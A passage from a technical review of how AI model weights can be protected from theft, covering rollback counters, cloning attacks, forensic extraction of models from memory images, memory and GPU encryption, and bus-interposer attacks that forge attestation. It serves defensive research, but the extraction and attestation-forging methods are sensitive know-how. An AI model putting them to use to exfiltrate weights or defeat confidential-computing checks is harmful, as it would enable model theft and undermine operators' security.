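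Ordinary TPM chips made this difficult. They had to have only 1,280 bytes of suitable storage, which lasted for about 100,000 writes. One write per second would have worn it out in less than 28 hours, so Parno and colleagues built a second version that writes to the chip only twice each time the computer starts. They estimated that a chip would then last more than 136 years, but this version needs a backup power supply. The basic version added 76 milliseconds to each request.

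The team checked the design's safety with a machine-verified proof of 5,816 steps. *System M* (Jia, Sen and colleagues, 2015) separately proved that a protected program can run only on the state left by its last completed run.

These proofs assume that the attacker can't physically read memory or processor registers. An attacker with a readable copy of the PIN checker's memory could look for the correct PIN instead of guessing. A counter can limit a copy only if the copy needs something that whatever holds the counter can withhold. If a model's weights are readable in S, the attacker can delete the instruction that checks the counter and use the model without limit.

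### Counters on another machine

A counter in a TPM belongs to one computer. Cloud operators often move programs between servers, which leaves the counter behind unless a trusted party helps to transfer it. Keeping counters on other machines avoids this problem. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) argues that a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently, and proposes that several processors assist one another.

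*CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to confidential virtual machines, a type of trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual machine. The cloud provider still controls the disks. Even if the machine encrypts everything it writes, a dishonest provider could replace a file with an older version that still passes every check. For instance, it could replace a repaired model with an earlier one that had a known backdoor.

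CVM-Store writes a counter value into the data it saves, and a trusted service elsewhere keeps the current value. Each time the machine starts, it must pass attestation before its owner sends the disk keys. The owner encrypts these keys so that only that machine can read them, and only until its next restart. A thief who copies only the disk therefore lacks the keys. The counter service rejects cloned copies, and it also rejects an old disk restored by the provider because the counter values don't match.

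Contacting an outside service takes time, so CVM-Store groups changes into batches and updates the counter once per batch, every 1 to 281 milliseconds depending on the settings. A forced crash can undo changes that the service hasn't yet confirmed. The loss is at most one batch if the system waits for confirmation, and up to two if it carries on meanwhile. A server that enforces a query limit should therefore withhold each answer until the service has confirmed the count. Otherwise, an attacker could roll the server back and query it again.

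For large files, the protected system came within about 1% of the disk's full speed when writing and within 1 to 19% when reading. At the highest reading speed, 13.3 GiB per second, 140 GB of weights would load in about ten seconds. Rollback protection is therefore practical for files the size of a large model. However, Sommer and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory, and their design relies on the processor to keep the running machine's memory unreadable.

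A counter must also work against copies that run at the same time. If an attacker starts two copies from the same state, neither has been rolled back, but each may accept its own set of guesses. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 designs that use SGX, Intel's technology for isolating part of a program in a protected area. Fourteen were vulnerable to this kind of cloning, including three that used counters to prevent rollback. One design avoided the problem by reserving every counter on the machine when it started, which left none for a clone or any other program.

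Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 vulnerable. None of the seven machine-learning designs was vulnerable by the study's standard, which counted only attacks that meaningfully exploit the enclave's state. That may be because a program that only answers queries has little state worth splitting, but a model with a usage limit or stored agent memory would have more.

The attacker in the study restarts programs from saved data on the same machine. SGX encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps a hardware record of which page belongs to which enclave, so an attacker can't copy a running enclave and start it elsewhere. This supports step 5. The designs failed where several copies could use the same key, and resisted copying where the hardware kept the key inaccessible.

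### When taking the copy leaves a trace

Step 2 fails if taking the snapshot has an effect the monitor can measure. The clearest example is a pause. CRIUgpu stopped a training job for more than a minute while saving it, and a monitor that reads the clock every second would detect such a gap.

The pause is of limited use to a defender. The hypervisor that pauses a virtual machine also supplies its clock, and can set the clock so that no time seems to have passed. The monitor would then need a time source outside the machine to detect the pause. Pauses also have innocent causes, such as routine maintenance, so treating each one as a theft would cause many false alarms. The monitor can't run during the pause, so the copy is complete before it can respond. Erasing the weights then achieves nothing, though an alarm could still prompt the operator to replace passwords and keys.

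A copy-on-write snapshot avoids a long pause and causes only a brief delay the first time a program changes each page of memory. The weights rarely change, so they would cause almost no delay, but the constantly changing key-value cache would cause more. A monitor might be able to measure these delays, but it would have to distinguish them from the ordinary variation in timing on a busy server.

Activity in shared hardware may also reveal a clone. Briongos and colleagues describe their earlier tool, CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect clones on the same machine. Each clone repeatedly fills the same small part of the processor's cache, a fast memory that programs share, and checks whether its data have been pushed out. The tool had an F1 score of up to 0.99, even while another program used the cache heavily. The F1 score accounts for both missed clones and false alarms.

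CloneBuster detects clones that run on the same processor because they are programmed to signal to one another through its cache. A copy on the attacker's own equipment can't affect that cache. Copying the data might disturb the cache if the data pass through the same processor, but CloneBuster was not designed to recognise that disturbance.

Physical theft of memory contents causes the most obvious interruption, because the attacker has to cut the power or restart the machine. This also stops the monitor, so it can't respond during the theft. Someone watching from outside could see that the machine had gone offline.

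### From a memory image to a working model

Step 3 means that a complete copy contains enough information to run the model, but that information may still be hard to extract. Three studies tested extraction on real memory images, at very different scales.

*DeepFreeze* describes the oldest and smallest attack covered here. Won and colleagues attacked a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive single-board computer, connected to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator. The attack needed physical access, a can of compressed air to chill the Raspberry Pi's memory, and less than $10 of equipment. The team estimated that other physical attacks on such devices cost from $1,000 to more than $100,000.

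The attack recovered the architecture of all six models tested. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. Inputs designed to fool a copy also tended to fool the original, so a thief could use the copy to prepare attacks on the model still in service.

At −30 °C, 99.96% of the data survived, but at −10 °C only 62% did. Repeating the attack didn't help much, because the errors tended to fall in the same places. When the team simulated the higher error rates reported in earlier work on other machines, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Retraining the damaged models without the original training data reduced that loss to less than 10%.

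These results apply to a device that doesn't clear its main memory when it restarts. They are weak evidence about data-centre servers, which are harder to attack this way. The study is mainly useful as an early demonstration that a slightly damaged memory image can still yield a working model.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) deals with models on a GPU. Its tool, AiP, is for investigators who need to examine a model that has continued to learn after release. In the paper's example, a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes, and the model in the car no longer matches the manufacturer's original file.

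Main memory holds the labels that GPU memory lacks, as part of the program's description of the model. AiP starts from the list of objects that Python keeps to manage its memory. There it finds the object that represents the model, then the name and shape of each layer, and then the addresses of the weights on the GPU. It discards addresses that don't lead to valid data. It then creates an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights.

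The team tested five architectures, each on three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, another common neural network library. AiP recovered every layer and every weight of all 30 models, and the copies matched the originals' accuracy on test data. The largest model had 94.6 million weights, and all ran on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes with PyTorch, and between 17 minutes and almost 6 hours with TensorFlow.

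These results confirm that scattering weights in GPU memory offers little protection against someone who also has a copy of main memory and can follow the program's records. The test machine already placed programs at random addresses, a standard security measure, but this didn't prevent recovery.

The team also tested changing weights by training two models continuously and taking ten snapshots of each, five minutes apart. Every recovered copy matched the accuracy of the model at the time of its snapshot. This result fits the earlier argument about consistent snapshots, although ordinary training isn't a moving-target transformation.

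AiP is good evidence for step 3 but not for step 2. The team copied main memory with a tool on the running machine, and their method for copying GPU memory stopped the model's process. They weren't trying to avoid detection, and a monitor on the same machine might well have noticed the copying. AiP also needs a complete memory image and a standard software library, though investigators can extend it to other libraries by describing how those store their data. A developer who redesigned the software down to the GPU driver could defeat it, but few would find this worth the effort.

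AiP doesn't recover the program code that runs the model, and many models include custom layers that a standard library can't run. *Achieving Zen*, a 2026 follow-up by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, recovers this code as well. Their tool, Zen, finds the compiled Python code in memory and compares both the code and the model's structure with a library of known open models. It then sets up the usual software for the closest match and adds whatever code is different.

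The team tested seven well-known models and 14 customised versions on a machine with one Nvidia A6000 GPU. Zen identified the right relative for all 21 and got every one running again, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In the most heavily customised model, 83.3% of the functions differed from those of its relative. Where the team had test data, the recovered models performed the same as before or nearly so. Without the added code, 13 of the 14 customised models could not run from their recovered weights and structure.

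The result for the Llama models is less certain. The team had no access to the original training data, so they read the output for 100 samples of text and judged whether it was reasonable. This would probably reveal a badly damaged model, but it might miss a small loss of ability. Zen also depends on having a closely related model in its library. That works for models that companies adapt from open ones, but a laboratory's own architecture might have no close public relative.

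An attacker with a CRIUgpu snapshot may not need tools such as AiP and Zen, because the restored program can locate its own weights. Restoring it requires compatible hardware and software, whereas AiP and Zen extract the model so that it can run elsewhere. In tests of both approaches, the largest language model had about 8 billion parameters.

Large deployed models are much bigger. A 70-billion-parameter model is almost nine times the size. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model in Brown and colleagues' estimates would take up 3.6 TB at 2 bytes per weight and need at least 19 accelerators with 192 GB each. A thief would have to copy every machine that holds part of the model. If the thief missed one, its share of the weights would be in R, and the copy would not run without repair.

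Still, the thief wouldn't have to copy all the machines at once. The weights don't normally change, so copies made on different days would fit together unless a defence had altered the weights on several machines in step. The serving software also has to record which part of the model each machine holds, and a full set of snapshots should include that record. Reassembling a model from several machines looks like extra work rather than a fundamental obstacle, but none of the three studies tried it.

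Both forensic tools also require readable memory. In the Zen study, Oygenblik and colleagues assume that hardware memory encryption does not interfere with the copy, and the AiP study says that trusted execution environments can limit what investigators acquire.

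## The case for encrypting memory with a key kept outside it

If a machine encrypts all of its memory and the key never enters that memory, a copy of the memory contains only ciphertext. The encrypted weights are in S and the key is in R, so an attacker who has S can't run the model. Forensic tools such as AiP and Zen also fail because they need readable memory. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker guessing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

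*Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (Buhren, Gueron and colleagues, 2016) makes the strongest claim for encrypting memory with a key kept outside it, calling this "perfect mitigation" of cold-boot and similar attacks. It describes these attacks as "static" because the attacker gets one copy of memory from one arbitrary moment. If the key is not in memory, that copy is ciphertext.

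The team also cautions that an attacker who can write to memory as well as read it may still succeed. They obtained a private signing key from an encrypted test system by corrupting its memory while it was in use. The claim therefore covers only a passive attacker with a single snapshot. It also assumes that the encryption covers every memory that holds the weights, and that the attacker can't get the processor to decrypt the data for them. The early designs didn't meet these conditions.

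### Keys in processor registers and graphics processors

The cold-boot attacks of 2008 exploited the values that disk encryption programs keep in memory beside their keys. AES works in rounds, each with its own key derived from the original, and most programs compute these round keys in advance to save time. In *Security Through Amnesia*, Simmons (2011) counts 20 values in memory from which an attacker could work out a single 128-bit key.

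His alternative, Loop-Amnesia, keeps a random master key in registers that the processor normally uses to count performance events. Main memory contains the disk key only in a form encrypted with the master key. To decrypt a disk block, Loop-Amnesia first turns off interrupts, since an interrupt could cause the processor to save its registers to memory. It then recovers the disk key in other registers, decrypts the block while recomputing each round key as needed, and clears those registers before turning interrupts back on.

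Simmons searched the memory of a running test machine and found neither the master key nor a readable disk key. The prototype roughly doubled disk access time and could use only one processor core. TRESOR, another modification of Linux from the same year, keeps its key in the debug registers, which programmers normally use to pause a program at a chosen point. Its developers reported no slowdown on processors with built-in AES instructions.

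Both systems protect the disk key but not the decrypted weights, which are in ordinary memory once the server has loaded them. Registers also do little to protect the key on a rented virtual machine, because a hypervisor snapshot has to include them for the machine to resume, so S includes the key.

*MEMSHIELD* (Santucci, Ingrassia and colleagues, 2019) extends encryption to a program's working memory and stores the key in a GPU. It keeps most of the program's pages encrypted in main memory. When the program tries to use an encrypted page, Linux suspends the program until a background process has had the GPU decrypt the page. Only a limited number of pages are readable at any time. Neither the program nor the Linux kernel needs any changes.

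MemShield would suit a program with a small amount of sensitive data better than a language model. A model running from main memory would read all its weights for every token. With 140 GB of weights, MemShield would have to decrypt nearly all of about 34 million 4 KB pages each time. It also doesn't encrypt GPU memory, where a large model's weights usually sit. Santucci and colleagues assume that administrators are trustworthy, since an administrator could copy memory without a cold-boot attack. MemShield therefore protects against someone who steals memory chips but not against an intruder who controls the host.

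### Encryption in the memory controller

Hardware can encrypt memory without suspending the program. All traffic between a processor and its memory chips passes through the memory controller, which in modern processors is on the same chip as the cores. AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME) and Intel's Total Memory Encryption (TME) add an AES engine there. The engine encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is ciphertext in the memory chips and plaintext in the processor's caches and registers.

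The hardware generates the SME key at random when the machine starts, and software can't read it. According to Buhren and colleagues, SME encrypts memory in units of 64 bytes, the amount a processor usually fetches at once. It stores no authentication tags, which would let the processor detect altered data. The researchers put the extra storage for such tags at more than 20%.

If the whole machine uses one key, a thief who removes the memory modules gets only ciphertext. But an intruder in the hypervisor can still read a customer's pages, because the memory controller decrypts them for the hypervisor as it would for any other software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main trusted execution environments for whole virtual machines, close this gap by giving each protected virtual machine its own key.

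Each request to memory carries a tag identifying the virtual machine that made it, and the memory controller uses the tag to choose the key. The hypervisor can't use another machine's tag. If it reads a protected page, it gets ciphertext on AMD processors and a fixed value on Intel's. The processor also checks which machine owns each page, so the hypervisor can't write to a protected page or secretly substitute another. When a protected machine pauses, the hardware saves its registers in encrypted memory, so a hypervisor snapshot doesn't expose them, whereas with TRESOR it would.

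In the hypothetical rented-server case, the intruder with the hypervisor password would now get an unreadable copy of main memory. But an intruder with an administrator's account inside the virtual machine could still make a process checkpoint containing readable data, because the processor decrypts memory for software running there.

SEV-SNP and TDX mix the memory address into the encryption, so identical data at two addresses produce different ciphertext. But the same data written twice to the same address produce the same ciphertext. Someone with several snapshots could therefore see which blocks had changed between them without being able to read any. This is one reason the claim applies only to a single snapshot.

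### From an encrypted disk to the arithmetic unit

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, applies these methods to language models. The paper sets out a general design and includes no performance tests. It deals with three parties who may not trust one another: the model's owner, the user who sends it data, and the cloud provider that runs the hardware.

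The design places a small program, the loader, inside a trusted execution environment. The loader decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns its answers. It contains no secrets of its own, so all three parties can inspect its code. They can also build it independently and check that the result matches the version on the server, which guards against a party who publishes harmless code but installs something else. The weights stay encrypted in ordinary cloud storage, and their key stays in a separate key management system.

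The paper describes several ways to include an accelerator. With an Nvidia H100, the loader runs in a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and the GPU has its own protected mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's mode needs a processor with a technology such as TDX or SEV.

Before the virtual machine uses the GPU, it checks that the GPU is genuine. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes this check. Nvidia burns a private identity key into each chip during manufacture and keeps no copy. The virtual machine's software generates a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing this number and measurements of its firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. A verification service checks the signature and confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.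 The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a session key to encrypt the data they exchange.

One block of weights then goes through these stages:

1. On the disk, the block is ciphertext.
2. The virtual machine proves to the key management system that it is running the approved loader. The system sends the weights key in a form that only this machine can decrypt. The key is plaintext inside the processor and ciphertext in the memory chips.
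3. The loader reads the block and decrypts it. The block is plaintext in the processor's caches and registers. If the processor moves it to main memory, the memory controller encrypts it.
4. Nvidia's driver, which also runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the block with the session key. It places the result in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that both the host and the GPU can read. The block is ciphertext there and on the PCIe link.
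5. The GPU copies the block, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it, and stores it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The block is now plaintext in the accelerator's memory.
6. For each token, the block travels from HBM through the GPU's caches to its registers and arithmetic units. It is plaintext throughout.

On the main processor, the block is plaintext only inside the chip and only briefly, while the model loads, but it stays plaintext in the GPU's memory for as long as the model runs, which may be weeks. Encrypting main memory therefore doesn't protect the largest and longest-lived copy of the weights, which depends on the GPU's own protections.

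Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant that keeps plaintext weights out of the main processor and its memory. The accelerator itself passes attestation and receives the weights key, while the processor only forwards data it can't read. In another variant, the accelerator has no protected mode, and the hardware allows only the protected virtual machine to use it. This is easier to apply to older accelerators, but the weights cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

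The design protects the model only while it is running. Unless the owner trained and finished the model inside a trusted execution environment, a plaintext copy existed before encryption, and an old backup may still contain it. The paper also warns that a thief can keep an encrypted weights file in the hope of getting its key years later. A memory snapshot is less useful for this because the keys that encrypt main memory are temporary and never leave the hardware, so there is normally no key left to steal once the virtual machine has shut down.

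### Whether accelerator memory is encrypted

Jain and colleagues claim that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which software may read HBM but do not encrypt its contents, so the memory can hold plaintext even when the GPU's connections are encrypted. They use this to argue for adding CloakLM even to servers with confidential computing.

Nvidia's documents for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, mostly support this account. Nertney describes 256-bit AES encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU, and a firewall that blocks unauthorised access from outside. In the bounce-buffer process, the GPU copies data into its internal memory, decrypts it and then works on it. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, says that once the GPU has decrypted its inputs, everything inside it runs in plaintext.

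One ambiguous sentence in the Nvidia paper could mean that the GPU does encrypt its memory. It mentions keys "used to encrypt/decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". This could also refer loosely to the keys for transfers between the two, which fits the described flow of data better.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the same process for Blackwell. It also corrects the CloakLM paper's claim that the links between GPUs are encrypted on both generations. Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and NVIDIA first encrypted these links in Blackwell. When a model is split across several GPUs, this traffic is mostly activations, because each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights. A recording device on the link would therefore reveal more about users' conversations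 than about the weights.

At least one Blackwell configuration has stronger protection. NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential-computing software describe a single-GPU mode that encrypts traffic between the GPU and "external video memory DRAM". This phrase fits a card whose memory chips sit on the circuit board, where someone could attach a recording device. It doesn't show that NVIDIA encrypts HBM, which sits inside the same package as the GPU.

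The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. StorageReview says this encryption applies to data "in transit". NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says the system protects GPU memory, which could mean either encryption or access control. It is therefore unclear from these descriptions whether data stored in Rubin's HBM are encrypted.

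| Generation | Link to the main processor | Links between GPUs | Data stored in accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode | Access-controlled, apparently plaintext |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Apparently plaintext in HBM; one single-GPU mode encrypts traffic to external memory |
| Vera Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | Access-controlled or encrypted; unclear which |

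Jain and colleagues seem to be right that resident weights are plaintext on Hopper and on Blackwell cards with HBM. How exposed the weights are depends on the attacker's access. In confidential mode, the GPU's firewall prevents the hypervisor and other virtual machines from reading the protected memory. Nvidia also disables the debugging port and stops the server's remote-management chip from reaching customer data.

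An attacker might restart the GPU, hoping its memory still contains the weights. Nertney says that after a reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the old contents, to prevent cold-boot attacks. An attacker also can't move HBM to another machine as they could an ordinary memory module.

That leaves flaws in the GPU's hardware or firmware, and physical attacks on the package. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its design covers. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probing could recover the weights even in confidential mode. This is plausible, but they tested CloakLM on L40S cards, which don't have that mode, so their experiments don't show how difficult such an attack would be.

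Encryption can still protect the data in a cold snapshot when access control fails. An attacker who gets around access control gets only ciphertext from the main processor's memory, but gets the weights from HBM. The claim of "perfect mitigation" therefore applies to main memory in a confidential virtual machine but not, on present evidence, to HBM on Hopper or Blackwell.

### Decrypting weights on the way into the chip

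An accelerator could keep plaintext weights out of its main memory by decrypting each piece only when it needs that piece. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes such a design for phones, vehicles and other small devices. In many of them, the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the weights. Naskar used administrator access to recover every byte of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, without exploiting a security flaw.

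Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and places a decryption circuit between that memory and the accelerator. As the accelerator fetches each 64-byte line, the circuit decrypts it and sends it to a small on-chip memory. Only the part of the model in use is ever in plaintext. Before the device switches to another task, the hardware erases the on-chip memory, which Naskar estimates would take less than 10 microseconds.

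The circuit must not make the accelerator wait. Tessera therefore uses counter mode, in which AES produces a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream, and the circuit combines these bits with the ciphertext. For a line at address P,

plaintext = ciphertext ⊕ AES(k, n ∥ ⌊P/64⌋),

where k is the key, n a number unique to the model, ∥ joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ flips each bit of the ciphertext wherever the keystream has a 1. The keystream depends on the address but not on the data, so the circuit can compute it before the data arrive.

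Naskar measured this margin on three devices, using AES in software as a stand-in for the circuit. A fetch from memory took 39 to 72 nanoseconds, while generating the keystream took 4 to 17. Only the final combining step should cause a delay, and he projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the available memory bandwidth. If the circuit instead waited for the data before starting AES, his model projects 72% to 94%, depending on the device. Nobody has built the chip, and the model leaves out some delays that occur in real memory, so he treats the figures as upper bounds.

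The formula also doesn't distinguish the four 16-byte blocks in a 64-byte line. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so each line needs four different inputs, but the model's number takes up 96 bits of the 128-bit input and the line number takes up the other 32. If the circuit used the same keystream for all four blocks, an attacker could combine two blocks of ciphertext to cancel it out and learn how the underlying weights differ. Numbering the blocks instead of the lines would solve this, but it would reduce the largest model Tessera can handle from 256 to 64 GiB.

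Naskar himself identifies the lack of integrity protection as the most urgent problem. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who can write to memory could damage selected weights without the key, and Tessera would not detect it. He suggests adding an authentication tag to each line and checking the tags against a single value stored on the chip, but leaves the design and its effect on speed to future work. The lack of integrity protection matters less for a cold snapshot, which only reads memory.

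His comparison with existing products is less convincing. He says AMD's SME and Intel's TME work on 4 KB pages, which would force an accelerator to fetch up to 32 times as much data as it needs. Buhren and colleagues list the unit for SME as 64 bytes, the same as Tessera's. The confusion may arise because the operating system marks whole pages for encryption, although the hardware encrypts each page in small units. If so, the 32-fold penalty doesn't apply to SME, and Tessera's main advantage is that it keeps the main processor from reading the weights.

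Tessera also bears on whether a data-centre GPU could encrypt its HBM. Jain and colleagues think the overhead would be prohibitive, since the GPU reads its weights for every token. Naskar estimates that a circuit able to decrypt 22.4 GB per second would need 0.04 mm² of chip area and 90 milliwatts. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second from HBM, around 150 times as much. If area and power scale in proportion, decrypting at that rate would take about 6 mm² and 13.5 watts, roughly 2% of the 700 watts that the largest H100 modules use.

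This is a rough calculation from estimates for a much smaller device, and it ignores any delay that encryption might add. Still, it suggests that encryption alone may add an acceptable overhead. Integrity protection could add more. If its tags took up 20% of memory, an 80 GB card would lose 16 GB.

### Performance overheads

On current GPUs, most of the overhead comes from moving data. According to Edgeless Systems, the main source appears to be the encrypted exchange between the virtual machine and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at normal speed because the data there are in plaintext.

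Language models suit this arrangement fairly well. The weights cross the link once, when the server starts. After that, the server sends the user's text to the GPU and receives new tokens, which are a few bytes each. The overhead should rise if the server often moves the key-value cache between GPU and main memory. For a single long request, the server might have to encrypt tens of gigabytes in each direction.

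Published measurements of the slowdown differ. The 10 to 20% delay that Jain and colleagues give for hardware isolation comes from earlier work. NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" from its own tests on Blackwell, which ran the language model Qwen 3.5 on the serving program SGLang with a range of request lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests. For Vera Rubin, it claims near-unencrypted performance across the rack. Because NVIDIA sells the hardware, independent tests on the same systems would be more persuasive.

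Overhead may nevertheless be lower on newer hardware. On Hopper, software encrypts data and copies them through the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a Blackwell GPU and a compatible main processor can encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, which removes the extra copying. The firmware, the drivers and any switch between the two chips must also support this, so buying a newer GPU may not be enough to get the faster method.

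## How encrypted memory fares against stronger attackers

When Buhren and colleagues called memory encryption a "perfect mitigation", they had in mind an attacker who gets one copy of memory and only reads it. Other researchers have since shown what stronger attackers can do. An intruder in the hypervisor can copy memory every hour. Someone with a device on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory modules, can record each transfer or change what the processor receives.

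### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Memory encryption on servers is deterministic, so data written twice to the same address give the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020), in *SEVurity*, give the formula for early AMD server processors. A 16-byte block of data m at address p becomes

c = AES(K, m ⊕ T(p)),

where K is the key and T(p), the tweak, is a number that depends on the address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next.

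Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no setting in a block of its own, and an attacker copies memory four times. The block's ciphertexts, shortened to two characters, are 7F, 7F, C2 and 7F. The attacker can see that the setting changed after the second copy and changed back after the third. If they find out that the first value was "no", they can read all four. A single copy would have contained only 7F, which doesn't reveal the setting.

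If a block has few possible values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. Weights are a poor target for this because a 16-byte block holds eight 2-byte weights, which have far too many plausible combinations to list. The server also writes the weights only once, so an attacker learns nothing from later copies except that the weights haven't changed.

Deterministic encryption endangers small secrets, such as signing keys, more than the model's weights. Programs that sign data with elliptic-curve cryptography often look up values in a small table, in an order that depends on a secret number. An attacker who recognises the table entries by their ciphertext can work out the order, then the secret number, and finally the key. A secret stolen this way may give access to the weights.

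*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical introduction from a confidential-computing company, reports that hypervisors have carried out practical attacks of this kind on AMD's protected virtual machines. Current AMD processors offer a setting called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. On older processors, or with the setting off, an intruder with the hypervisor password could still learn something from a series of snapshots.

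### Putting old ciphertext back

With encryption alone, the processor can't tell whether memory has returned the data it last stored, so an attacker can roll back a single block. Suppose the setting in the example records whether a user may log in. An attacker saves the ciphertext for "yes", waits until the program changes the setting to "no", and puts the old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it correctly and lets the user in.

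Encrypted memory needs two checks to detect tampering. An integrity check detects altered or relocated blocks using a tag, a short value that the processor computes from the data, its address and a secret key. An attacker can still pass this check by restoring an old block together with its old tag. A freshness check detects this by also comparing the block with a record of its latest version, which the attacker must be unable to change.

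AMD's early designs had neither check. In the formula above, ciphertext moved from address p to address q decrypts to

m ⊕ T(p) ⊕ T(q).

AMD relied on a moved block decrypting to gibberish, but anyone who knows the tweaks can predict the result. Wilke and colleagues worked out the tweaks by experiment. They needed control of the hypervisor and a few megabytes of memory with known contents, but no special hardware. By reusing ciphertext already in memory, they ran code of their choice inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Such code can read the machine's decrypted memory. Earlier attacks relied on manipulating the machine's network or disk traffic, which is easier to notice. A revised encryption formula in AMD's later processors was just as vulnerable.

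The study is now mainly of historical interest, because SEV-SNP's page-ownership checks prevent the hypervisor from moving or replacing ciphertext in this way. However, those checks control which software may use a page and don't add a cryptographic tag to the data, so they don't constrain a device between the processor and the memory modules.

### Devices on the memory bus

Such a device is called an interposer. Researchers once estimated that a setup for recording memory traffic cost about $170,000. In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that used far cheaper equipment.

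| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Hardware cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

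WireTap applied the dictionary method to SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand electronics. Extracting the key took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. With the key, the team could sign a report that any program they chose was running inside a genuine enclave. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private with SGX, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

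Battering RAM also changes the signals on the bus, making two addresses lead to the same memory cells (aliasing). An attacker can then reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't protect. Intel says the attack on SGX allows arbitrary reads and writes of protected memory. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack leaves no trace.

The same team had published an earlier aliasing attack, BadRAM, in 2024. AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the server starts and records the completed check in the attestation report. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), which announces a talk on both attacks, explains that Battering RAM gets past this defence by introducing its alias later, while the server is running. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

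*TEE.fail* is the most relevant of the three to current servers. It extends WireTap's method to DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. The attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. The setup can observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for these protections, so the operating system has to place the data of interest on the channel being observed.

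The team extracted an Intel key from a server with the best attestation status, "UpToDate". They could then sign false reports for SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding did not stop them, because it restricts the hypervisor but not a device on the bus.

Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and he puts the time needed at three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that relies on TEEs, puts it at about 15 minutes. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

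TEE.fail also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators, although it doesn't break their encryption or read their memory. A GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine the GPU serves, so an attacker can present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Together with a forged report for the main processor, this makes an unprotected machine look protected. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with a chat interface for a language model, which passed NVIDIA's check while running without hardware protection. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

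Neither group copied a large model's weights. On a GPU server, the weights are mostly in the accelerator's own memory, which an interposer on the main memory bus can't observe. The keys are still dangerous because an attacker can extract one from a server they bought and use it to sign reports for any computer, without going near the data centre where the model runs.

### Attacks that need no physical access

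Vendors can counter an interposer with locks and guards, but some attacks on protected memory need only software. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave without decrypting any memory. Their attacker has full administrator rights on the server and can send the model any input, but doesn't need to see its outputs.

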